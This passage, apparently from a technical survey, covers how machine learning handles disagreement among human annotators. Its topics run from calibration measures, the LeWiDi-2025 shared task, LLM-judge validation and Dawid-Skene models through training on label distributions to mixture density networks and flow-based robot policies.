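ECE is defensible if a developer wants the probability that most people would call a comment offensive. In that case, 60% is underconfident when it is certain that most people would. The criticism applies when someone reads the 60% as the share of people who would call the comment offensive, which is how a model trained on label distributions expresses disagreement.

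Later work has largely accepted the criticism. In Kohli's experiments, majority-vote training scored better than training on label distributions under ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but worse under all four measures based on the full distribution. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, reject ECE for disputed items and use KL divergence, with the Brier score (a squared difference between probabilities) as a check. When they had people relabel images of digits, the majority label changed for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of deliberately ambiguous synthetic ones. They warn that a model trained on the new label distributions might therefore become more accurate just because the majority labels are better, so they also trained models on the new majority votes alone.

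### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task, a competition in which research teams predict the same hidden labels. It scored systems entirely on how well they predicted disagreement among annotators. In Task A, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item. In Task B, they predicted which answer each annotator gave. Task B is more demanding, because a system can predict that an item will split people evenly without being able to predict who will be on which side.

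The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, citing research that found it counterintuitive in several ways. For Task A they used Manhattan distance on categories and Wasserstein distance on rating scales. For Task B they used the error rate on categories and the average error, as a fraction of the scale's range, on rating scales. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table gives the best score on each dataset and, in brackets, the score of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better.

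| Dataset | Annotators per item | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony, yes or no, nine languages | about 5 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| VariErr NLI | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

The team Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks with a language model that was given many of an annotator's earlier answers before predicting the next one. A smaller model from the team twinhter won Task B on the last two datasets, where the same four people labelled everything. The leading systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which could reveal much of the answer if they were written about the item being predicted. Individual prediction was hardest for irony, which had 506 annotators. Only Opt-ICL was significantly better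 than the baseline there, and it got 29% of the answers wrong.

The three best teams in Task A built their distributions from predictions for individual annotators. This may have helped with sampling error, since a system that is given the identities of the five people who answered doesn't have to predict the share in the whole population. But it works only for annotators who appear in the training data. Everyone in the test data did, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict other people's labels. Manhattan distance is also a questionable choice with about five labels per item, for the reason given in the 90–10 example. One of the two teams that tied for first in Task A on irony trained its model directly on that distance.

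### Validating a judge when several ratings are defensible

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to rate the outputs of other systems. They usually check such a judge by comparing its ratings with the majority vote of human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison can lead them to choose the wrong judge, even with many raters, if individual raters find more than one answer reasonable.

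Suppose 40 of 100 raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 30 find both answers defensible. If those last 30 choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, 40% of the labels are "toxic". A judge with the same views might choose "toxic" when both answers are defensible, which gives 70%. The results differ by 30 percentage points even though the judge and the raters agree about the comment. Guerdan and colleagues therefore distinguish a forced choice from a response set, which contains every answer the rater finds reasonable. They prove that even without careless errors, forced choices determine the response sets only if the options cover every case, for example by including a "maybe" that raters must choose when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

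In their simulations, when a task had such complete options, one rating per item was enough to select a judge that did as well as one selected with three ratings per item on a task without them. Careless errors mattered less than how people and judges resolved forced choices, partly because the simulations included errors by people but not by judges.

Guerdan and colleagues' first test on real data used online comments rated for toxicity. The data had no response sets, so they had to assume how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, majority agreement selected a judge whose decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched people's 61% of the time, while a squared-error measure on response sets selected one that matched 6% of the time. If 30% would, majority agreement selected a judge that matched 55% of the time, though another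 matched 84% of the time. No agreement measure found the best judge under every assumption, so the test is a better argument for collecting response sets than for any formula applied to forced choices. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. It reports that validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

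The wording of the question matters too. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research in which people who could tick every answer that applied tended to tick the first plausible one and give little thought to the rest. For their digits, Pavlovic and colleagues instead asked people to mark each possible answer separately as "yes", "no" or "unsure".

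## Training classifiers on votes, label distributions and individual annotators

When six of ten people find a comment offensive, a developer can train a classifier on the majority label, "offensive", on the 60–40 split, or on the individual answers, so that it predicts what each person would say. The best choice depends on why the people disagreed.

### Weighting votes by estimated accuracy

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, including people who click at random. Without the right answers, a developer can't directly check who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate observers' error rates without those answers. They developed it for patient records, which contain mistakes that can't be checked against a correct version.

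Their model assumes that each item has one true category $z$. A share $\pi_k$ of items belongs to category $k$, and annotator $j$ gives label $l$ to an item of category $k$ with probability $\theta_{j,k,l}$. The table of these probabilities for one person is called a confusion matrix. Given these numbers and the labels $y_j$, the probability of each true category is

$$P(z = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}.$$

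Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators label an item 1, and another labels it 2. The two who chose 1 give that label to 75% and 65% of category 1 items, but also to 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The one who chose 2 gives that label to 80% of category 2 items and 10% of category 1 items. Multiplying each category's frequency by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 1 won the vote, but its probability is only 11%, and would be 34% if the two categories were equally common.

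Nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm starts with a guess at the true categories, often the majority votes, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If an annotator's answers have nothing to do with the item, their votes cancel out of the formula. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, as long as there aren't too many who are always wrong.

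Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced judgments of which sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 judgments per sentence. Most of the labels it inferred had high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Crowdsourcing cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

But that certainty depends on there being one true answer. Suppose "offensive" and "not offensive" are equally common overall, and every annotator has an estimated accuracy of 80% on both. Each vote for "offensive" then multiplies the odds that the comment is offensive by four, and each vote against divides them by four. A 6–4 split in favor of "offensive" gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, while a 60–40 split gives odds of more than a trillion to one.

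This is reasonable if the comment has a true label and people make independent mistakes. But if people have different standards, then as more of them answer, the model assigns ever higher probability to a label that 40% still reject, and it treats the minority's considered judgments as errors.

The independence assumption can fail even when there is one true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it the model's key assumption, and describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless proven very useful. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a text collection in which several annotators missed the same hard-to-recognise names. A sarcastic remark that fools one reader will probably fool others too, so their votes provide less evidence than the formula assumes. The method suits questions that a better-informed observer could settle, such as what a patient's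 record should have said, but not whether a joke is in poor taste.

### The loss on a label distribution

Training on everyone's labels doesn't require a special loss. Suppose $n_c$ of $N$ people chose answer $c$, and the model gives it probability $q_c$. The average of the ordinary cross-entropy loss over the individual labels is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\ln q_{y_j} \;=\; -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\ln q_c,$$

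which is the cross-entropy against the label distribution. Ten copies of the comment, each with one person's label, therefore train a model in the same way as one copy with a 60–40 target. (If some inputs have more labels than others, separate copies give those inputs more weight unless the developer corrects for it.)

If six of ten annotators choose a label, predicting that label with 60% probability gives a lower average loss over all ten annotations than predicting it with 99% (0.67 against 1.85). A majority vote removes the four dissenting labels, so the loss becomes 0.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 99%. Training on separate labels and training on shares therefore have the same optimum, at 60%, while training on the vote pushes the model towards 100%.

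A model trained on majority votes may stay uncertain if it can't tell similar comments apart. It then learns how often the vote on such comments comes out as "offensive". If 60% of people would call each of them offensive, a vote among five people gives that result 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 people about 98% of the time. The model's probability therefore becomes a worse estimate of the share of people who would call a comment offensive as more people vote, even though the vote itself becomes more reliable.

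In theory, a model can learn how annotators split from one label per comment, if the developer picks each annotator at random. Each label changes the model's score for "offensive" in proportion to $y - q$, where $y$ is 1 if the annotator said yes and 0 if not, and $q$ is the model's predicted probability of a yes. If six in ten annotators say yes and $q$ is already 0.6, six labels in ten raise the score in proportion to 0.4 and the other four lower it in proportion to 0.6, so the changes cancel on average. This also works when the labels come from different comments, as long as the comments are similar and numerous.

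A network usually goes through its training data many times, with the same label for each comment every time. A large network can memorise that one sarcastic comment is offensive and another isn't, and give both answers a probability of 99%. Those predictions reflect who happened to label each comment, and the network will tend to be overconfident about new comments. Memorising a 60–40 target does much less harm, since the network still predicts 60%. Developers can reduce the problem by stopping training early, or by drawing a new label for each comment on every pass through the data, though that requires several labels per comment.

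### Experiments with majority votes and label distributions

Singh and colleagues compared training on majority votes with training on label distributions. To isolate the effect of the target, they kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained only a small two-layer network on its outputs. They chose the training settings separately for each type of target and repeated the final runs with ten random seeds. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predictions and people's answers, where lower is better.

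| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | Trained on majority votes | Trained on label distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 3,700 | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Hard photos | 1,103 | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%. The abstract gives an average of 32%, but the divergence fell that much only on the photos. On ChaosNLI, the entropy correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28, a clear improvement, but the classifier was still poor at identifying the sentences that people disagree about. Singh and colleagues also found that models trained on majority votes began to overfit earlier.

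They argue that when disagreement is legitimate, the label distribution is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. That seems right for the distribution in the whole population, but the shares among six or seven annotators are still an estimate and include any mistakes the annotators made.

Some of the apparent benefit of label distributions can come from corrected majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects on their relabelled digits, which had about six labels per image from 480 annotators. On the deliberately ambiguous digits, replacing the original labels with new majority votes raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points on images that annotators agreed on and by 1 to 4 points on disputed ones. Replacing those votes with label distributions added another 4 to 7 points on both kinds of image. On ordinary handwritten digits, the new votes made little difference,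 and label distributions added 1 to 5 points.

The effect on the predicted probabilities was larger. On disputed handwritten digits, the KL divergence of LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, fell from 1.66 with majority votes to 0.67 with label distributions. It barely changed on undisputed digits, as expected from the formula, because the two targets are identical when everyone agrees. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that six good labels per image can be enough and that fifty, the number used in earlier work, are not strictly necessary. But they didn't train on fifty labels for comparison, so their results show that six labels help but don't rule out a further gain from more.

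In a smaller study, *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) used only three labels per document to train classifiers to recognise whether a text supports or opposes a claim on a controversial topic. When RoBERTa was trained on label distributions, its F1 score rose from 57.2 to 61.9 and its average confidence fell from 57% to 49%. There were only 139 test documents, so the gain in F1 could easily be luck. Part of the drop in confidence may come from the softmax function that Muscato and colleagues describe using to make the distributions. If they applied it to the vote counts, three identical votes among four categories would become 87% rather than 100%.

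They also repeated the experiment with labels from three language models, and label distributions didn't improve RoBERTa's F1 score at all. This result is little evidence about such labels, because the scores are exactly those of a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

A label distribution doesn't record who gave which answer. Suppose the same ten people judge two comments, and six find each one offensive. The same six people may object to both comments, or only two people may. The label distributions are identical in either case, so they don't show how many of the ten would object to both comments on a page that contained them.

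A classifier can keep this information by predicting each person's answer separately. Shared layers turn the comment into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and each annotator $a$ has a small output layer, called a head, that predicts that person's answer from $h(x)$. The loss for a comment includes only the heads of the people who labelled it. The shared layers learn from everyone's labels, so each head has to learn only how one person differs from the rest. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran used this design in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), an influential paper on subjective labels.

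Alternatively, a single output layer can take $h(x)$ and an annotator embedding, a short list of numbers learned for each person. People who answer alike end up with similar embeddings, so the labels of similar people can improve predictions for someone who gave few labels.

Averaging the individual predictions gives a label distribution, but the separate predictions also show how it arises. If six heads give "offensive" 95% and four give it 5%, the average is 59% and the disagreement is between people. If all ten heads give it 59%, the comment may be one that each person could judge either way, or the heads may lack data. Dawid and Skene's model also has parameters for each annotator, but it treats every difference as error about a shared truth, and its error rates depend only on the true category, whereas a head can learn that someone objects to swearing but not to sarcasm.

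Predicting each annotator's answer also lets a developer change whose answers count. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to a group in which 70% find a comment offensive, and the rest belong to a group in which 20% do. The pooled share is 60%. If the platform's users are evenly divided between the two groups, weighting the answers to match them gives 45%, and the majority verdict changes to "not offensive". *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's user specify the make-up of a jury. The system then selects matching annotators from the dataset, and the classifier predicts how each would vote. Someone must still choose whose votes count, but the choice is explicit. Reward models that adapt to individual users apply a similar idea to chatbots.

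The main drawback of modelling annotators individually is that it requires many labels from each person. A head with 768 input features has 769 parameters for a single yes-or-no question, too many to estimate reliably from 70 labelled images, the average per annotator in Pavlovic and colleagues' study. Embeddings need fewer parameters per person, but they don't remove the problem. A new person has no head or embedding until they have labelled something, unless the model can infer one from other information about them.

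### Language models and annotator distributions

A chatbot can state its estimate in words, for example that 60% of people would find a comment offensive. Cross-entropy on the words doesn't measure how close the stated number is to the right one, so Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their language model, which has about 7 billion parameters, writes several responses to each question, each with a probability for every answer. The reward for a response is

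$$r = \tilde H(p)\,\bigl[1 - D(\hat p, p)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of people's labels, $\hat p$ is the stated distribution and $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1). The weight $\tilde H(p)$ is the entropy of people's labels divided by its maximum, and is meant to make training focus on disputed items. The results on ChaosNLI were:

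| Training | Distance from people's labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority answer | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for the distribution, without the weight | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Reward for the distribution, with the weight | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority answer made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from people's answers. On the two emotion datasets, however, it also moved the probabilities closer to people's answers, though not as close as the distribution reward did.

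The weight probably helps little. It multiplies the rewards of all responses to the same question by the same number. According to the main text, the training algorithm then subtracts the average reward for that question and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels nearly all of the weight's effect unless people were almost unanimous. On GoEmotions, one of the emotion datasets, the distance was slightly worse with the weight (0.465) than without it (0.449).

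It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning improves on simpler methods. On one half of ChaosNLI, a 2022 method had a reported distance of 0.181 and an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 0.191 and 77.5% for SHALA-LLM. On the other half, SHALA-LLM did better on both measures. Wu and colleagues rightly warn that the models and experimental set-ups differ.

Their example of the trained model's reasoning also raises some doubt. People had split 45% for entailment, 17% for neutral and 38% for contradiction. The untrained model gave contradiction 100%. The trained model wrote that several readings were valid, with neutral moderately likely and contradiction highly likely, but then gave neutral 50% and contradiction 30%.

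Without such training, language models predict disagreement less well. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. In 98% of matched comparisons on disputed items, asking a model what share of people would say yes gave an estimate closer to the actual share than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Counting the ten answers was better for predicting the majority label.

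Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chatbots with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which they describe as optimised on tasks with a single correct answer, such as mathematics. On disputed items, the reasoning models estimated the share of people choosing each label more accurately than the ordinary chatbots in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer didn't reliably help. Asking the ordinary chatbots to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself isn't the problem. In a sample of 40 items on which the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning models' answers mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary chatbots' answers took people's different backgrounds into account.

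The 18% comes from items that Ni and colleagues selected because at least a third of annotators were in the minority. On a random sample of items, the reasoning models came closer in 62% of comparisons. Both results may occur because reasoning models give more extreme estimates, which are right for most items but wrong for disputed ones.

A model can also do well on the disputed items by always predicting close to 50%. Answering "50%" every time would be off by at most 17 points on each item, and almost none of the language models had an average error below 17 points. ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on people's labels, had an average error of 9 points on disputed pairs of chatbot replies, half that of the best language model. But on the random sample of pairs, its predictions had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed (0.003, compared with 0.23 for the best language model),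 so it may have learned little more than to stay near 50%.

For hate speech, a small model fine-tuned on people's labels reached a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. Ni and colleagues conclude that human labels remain highly valuable for predicting disagreement.

Their models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used three newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with additional reasoning switched off. On two datasets, the models' probabilities were always closer to people's vote shares than their single most probable label was. This is a weak test, because a single label is a poor match for any split vote. Wang and Li also estimated quantities such as the difference in hate speech rates between platforms. Without human correction, probabilities gave better estimates than single labels in five of nine comparisons.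 With a few hundred human labels to correct the models' errors, probabilities gave better estimates in all nine.

### More inputs or more labels per input

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels might collect one label for each of 1,000 comments or ten for each of 100. Suppose they want to estimate the average share of people who find a certain kind of comment offensive. The true average is 60%, and the share varies between comments with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 points with one label per comment and about 2.4 points with ten, because the 100 comments may not be typical. If new comments are free, collecting one label per comment is the best way to estimate this average.

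The same reasoning roughly applies to training a classifier, which has to learn what similar inputs have in common. But this reasoning leaves out the memorisation problem, and new inputs aren't always available. A clinic may have only a few hundred scans of a rare disease, and then extra labels are the only way to learn more from them.

Some uses also require several labels per input. Dawid and Skene's model can't estimate error rates if no two people label the same item. With only one label per item, a majority vote is just one person's answer, and a test set can't show which items people dispute. Annotator heads instead need many labels from each person. If ten people label a hundred comments each, the thousand labels are enough to learn something about those ten people but not about the population. Having 500 people label two comments each gives a much better sample of people, but almost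 no information about any one of them.

The experiments above don't settle how to divide a fixed budget between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item. Singh and colleagues say that label distributions help more when each item has more labels, but they compared different datasets, and KL divergence fell less on ChaosNLI, which has a hundred labels per item, than on the politeness data, which has about seven. Kohli found that three labels per item kept most of the improvement in KL divergence from using a hundred, but the inputs were the same throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the model could have improved if the other 97 labels had gone to new inputs.

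Collecting three labels for every item and adding more only where annotators disagree saves money but distorts the recorded shares. If 60% of people would say yes to an item, the first three annotators all say yes 22% of the time and all say no 6% of the time, and collection stops in both cases. If the remaining cases each get seven more labels, the recorded share of yes answers averages about 63%.

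Active learning automates such decisions by choosing the next input to label, often one about which the model is uncertain. Gruber and colleagues point out that it usually assumes each input has one true label, which the annotator supplies without error. If people are evenly split over a comment, a good model will keep predicting 50% however many labels it receives, and an algorithm that selects inputs only by the model's uncertainty may keep requesting more. Gruber and colleagues therefore want the algorithm to choose the annotator as well as the input. For the disputed comment, this could mean asking someone from a group that hasn't yet judged it, or moving on to another comment.

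## Mixture outputs for numerical targets and demonstrations

A classifier can represent disagreement by giving each possible answer a probability. This works for the ten raters, whose scale has only five values. It is less practical for a steering angle or the path of a robot's hand, which have too many possible answers to list. For such targets, developers usually train a network with squared error to output a single number for each quantity.

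### Why squared error leads to the average

Take a single input, and let $\mu$ be the average of all the labels that people would give it. If the network outputs $f$ and a randomly chosen person gives the label $y$, the error is $(f-\mu) + (\mu-y)$. Squaring this and averaging over people gives

$$E[(f-y)^2] = (f-\mu)^2 + E[(y-\mu)^2].$$

The cross term drops out because $\mu-y$ averages to zero. The last term is the variance of the labels, which doesn't depend on the output, so the error is lowest when $f=\mu$. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) notes that the argument assumes a network flexible enough to choose the best output for each input separately.

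If five of the ten raters give 0 and five give 4, an output of 2, a rating nobody gave, has an average squared error of 4, while an output of 0 or 4 has an error of 8. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because every output from 0 to 4 has the same average absolute error. If six raters give 4 and the other four give 0, the output with the lowest absolute error is 4, which leaves out the minority's rating just as a majority vote does.

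The average does little harm if the labels scatter around one peak, or if the values between the labels are also acceptable. If half of the drivers approach a junction at 20 km/h and half at 30, a car that approaches at 25 will probably be fine. The average is a bad answer when unacceptable values lie between the acceptable ones. If people show a robot how to pass an obstacle on the left and on the right, the average of their paths runs into the obstacle.

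*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) demonstrated this with a simulated two-joint arm. The network had to find joint angles that put the end of the arm at a given point. The arm can reach some points in two ways, with its elbow up or down. Squared error trains a network to predict the average of those two poses, which is always a straight arm, so the network trained this way overshot these points.

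### Mixture density networks

Bishop's solution was to have the network output the parameters of a whole distribution. The distribution is a mixture of $m$ bell curves (Gaussians), called components. For each component, the network outputs three numbers:

1. A score. The softmax function turns the scores of all the components into weights $w_i$, which are positive and add up to 1.
2. A mean $\mu_i$, the centre of the bell curve.
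3. A number whose exponential is the width $\sigma_i$ (the standard deviation), which is therefore always positive.

All of these depend on the input $x$, so the network can predict one peak for one reply and two for another. If the target consists of several numbers, such as two joint angles, each component has a mean for each of them. For a single number, the density at the label $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(y), \qquad \phi_i(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(y-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2}.$$

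The loss is the negative logarithm of this density, $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, so a model does well if it gives a high density to the labels people chose. Here are two models of the ten ratings:

| Model | Density at 0 and at 4 | Density at 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component: mean 2, width 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 2.11 |
| Two equal components: means 0 and 4, widths 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.92 |

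The single bell curve has the right average and the right spread, but its density is highest at the rating nobody chose.

Nobody has to decide in advance which component should account for which label. Training works this out through each component's responsibility for a label, the share of the total density that comes from that component:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i\,\phi_i(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(y)}.$$

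The gradient of the loss is $w_i - r_i$ for the score behind the weight, $r_i(\mu_i-y)/\sigma_i^2$ for the mean, and $r_i\left(1-(y-\mu_i)^2/\sigma_i^2\right)$ for the logarithm of the width. Training moves each parameter against its gradient, so a component gains weight if its responsibility is greater than its current weight. Its mean moves towards the label. The component becomes wider if the label is more than one width from the mean and narrower if the label is closer.

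Suppose the components have means of 1 and 3, widths of 1 and equal weights, and the next label is 4. The component at 3 is responsible for 98% of the density at 4, and the component at 1 for 2%. Each mean moves towards the label in proportion to its component's responsibility times its distance from the label, which is 0.98 for the upper mean and only 0.05 for the lower one, although the lower one is three times as far away. A label of 0 mostly moves the lower mean down, so the components move apart until there is one at each peak. Bishop shows that at the optimum, each mean is the average of the labels weighted by the component's responsibility for them, so the network still averages, but mostly among labels near the same peak.

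A network with two components reduced the robot arm's typical positioning error from 0.058 to 0.005, where the arm's total length is 1.

A robot can carry out only one movement, so it still has to choose. Using the mean of the whole mixture brings back the original problem, because that mean is the conditional average. Bishop suggests using the centre of the component with the largest weight. This may not be the component with the highest peak, since one with 30% of the weight and a width of 0.1 has a higher peak than one with 70% and a width of 1. Choosing by weight is safer when a component has become too narrow for lack of data.

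### Unused components, vanishing widths and many dimensions

A component can stop learning if its weight is close to zero. Its responsibility for any label that another component fits reasonably well is then also close to zero, and all three gradients nearly vanish. Two components can also start out identical. Their outputs then receive identical gradients, so the components may stay together and act as one. In either case, the mixture collapses, and a network with two components can end up with the single bell curve around 2. The usual precaution is to start with the means far apart, for example by clustering the training labels and placing one component at the centre of each cluster.

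The widths can shrink towards zero because the ten ratings are all exactly 0 or 4, so narrower components always fit them better. Reducing the width from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the average loss from 0.92 to −1.38, and a width of 0.005 lowers it to −3.69. The loss has no minimum. If a new rater gives a 3, the model with widths of 0.05 has a loss of about 199 on that rating. As Bishop says, the exponential avoids widths of zero, but it still allows them to get arbitrarily close to zero.

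A simple fix is to set a minimum width. For ratings on a fixed scale, one can also replace the density at a rating, such as 4, with the probability of the interval around it, from 3.5 to 4.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss can no longer fall without limit. *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks* (Hjorth and Nabney, 1999) developed a Bayesian form of regularisation, which discourages extreme parameters, and compared it with stopping training early.

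The developer must also choose the number of components. With too few, one component has to cover two peaks, so Bishop recommends at least as many as the largest number of separate answers to any input. Extra components did little harm in his preliminary experiments, because the network can give them almost no weight or merge them with others. On a problem with three branches, five components gave almost the same result as three. The developer can compare different numbers by their loss on labels that weren't used in training. The components don't necessarily correspond to groups of people, because a single lopsided peak may need two components even if all the raters share one standard.

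Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning in an Uncertain World* that mixture density networks can be difficult to train on targets with many dimensions because high-dimensional Gaussians are numerically unstable. Small differences add up across dimensions. Suppose a target has 1,000 numbers and two components have equal weights and widths. If one component's squared distance from the label, measured in widths, is smaller by 0.1 per number, its density is higher by a factor of $e^{50}$. That component gets practically all the responsibility, so chance differences early in training can determine which components learn anything. Rupprecht and colleagues instead train a network to make several separate guesses and mainly update the closest one.

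The number of peaks can also grow too quickly for a fixed list to cover. A robot that can pass each of ten obstacles on either side has 1,024 possible routes.

### Flow matching and diffusion

Flow matching and diffusion don't need a fixed number of components. The network learns to turn random noise into a plausible answer, and different noise can lead to a different answer. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe how flow matching works for robots. For an observation $o$ and a recorded action $a$, training draws random noise $z$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the action with the noise:

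$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z.$$

The network $b$ receives the observation, the mixture and the time, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a-z$. The loss is the squared error

$$E\,\lVert b_t(I_t\mid o)-(a-z)\rVert^2.$$

To produce an action, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Pan and colleagues use nine steps.

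Since the loss is a squared error, the network learns an average here too, but it learns a separate average direction for each position and time. The position gradually becomes more informative about where the path is going. In the example of the ten ratings, the noise is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At $t=0$, the position is pure noise, independent of the label, so the average direction from every position is towards 2.

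A path that is at 2.5 halfway through either started at 1 and is heading for 4, or started at 5 and is heading for 0. Noise of 1 is about 55 times as likely as noise of 5, so the path has a 98% chance of heading for 4, and the average direction is strongly upwards. If samples follow the exact average directions, those that start from noise above 2 end at 4 and those that start from noise below 2 end at 0, so half of the samples land on each peak.

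Diffusion is closely related to flow matching. Training adds noise to the recorded actions, and the network learns to remove it step by step. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) describes diffusion as based on a random process and flow matching as based on an ordinary differential equation, but finds the two mathematically close enough that its steering methods work for both.

The main drawbacks of flow models are that they are slower and less transparent. A mixture density network outputs its mixture weights in one pass, so a developer can read a predicted 50–50 split directly from them. A flow model needs several passes for each sample and many samples to estimate the split.

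Flow models can still produce answers between the peaks. In the example, noise just above 2 must become 4 and noise just below 2 must become 0. A network's output changes gradually, so noise very close to 2 will produce ratings that nobody gave. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how many well-separated peaks can each receive more than a given probability. The limit depends on how sharply the output can change with the noise, relative to the distance between the peaks.

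In simulated navigation tasks with two or four possible routes, a flow-based policy succeeded in at least 99% of attempts. On two tasks with sixteen routes, it found all or nearly all of the routes but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of attempts. Its output also changed less sharply between routes on those tasks, and a large share of the noise inputs between those for two routes produced invalid paths.

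Datres and colleagues also analyse policies that receive a random code along with the observation. During training, a second network computes the code from the recorded action, so the code can indicate whether the demonstrator went left or right. A penalty keeps these codes similar to the random ones the policy will receive after training. If the penalty is too strong, the codes lose this information and the policy can no longer distinguish the routes. They say the default penalty in ACT, a robot policy of this kind, is likely to have this effect.

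### Robots that learn from demonstrations

In behavioural cloning, a policy learns to copy the action that a demonstrator took in each situation. Several methods try to stop the policy from averaging different demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes Behavior Transformers, a 2022 method that groups actions into bins, predicts a bin and adds a correction to get a precise action. This resembles a mixture with fixed centres. Diffusion Policy, from 2023, generates a whole sequence of actions by removing noise.

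A policy that chose a direction again at every moment could go left, then right, and still hit the obstacle. Producing a sequence of actions reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could represent both left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent in complex city traffic. To improve the policy, the paper adds an ordinary regression output during training and removes it afterwards.

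Diffusion and flow policies became popular partly because researchers believed they succeeded by capturing several modes. Pan and colleagues dispute this explanation, arguing that earlier comparisons often gave the newer policies better network architectures. When they trained ordinary regression policies with the same architectures on 28 common benchmarks, flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision, such as inserting and hanging a tool.

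This also makes some older evidence less convincing. *Physical AI* cites a task on which implicit behavioural cloning, which searches for actions that a network scores highly, succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for training with squared error. The task had a tolerance of one millimetre, so the need for precision may explain much of the difference.

Pan and colleagues then looked for separate modes in the flow policies. They chose situations that seemed especially ambiguous, such as a robot facing the middle of a T-shaped block that it could push from either side (a benchmark called Push-T). Repeated samples formed a single cluster. They also replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should fail badly if the samples form separate modes. The success rates barely changed:

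| Task | One random sample | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 80% | 76% |

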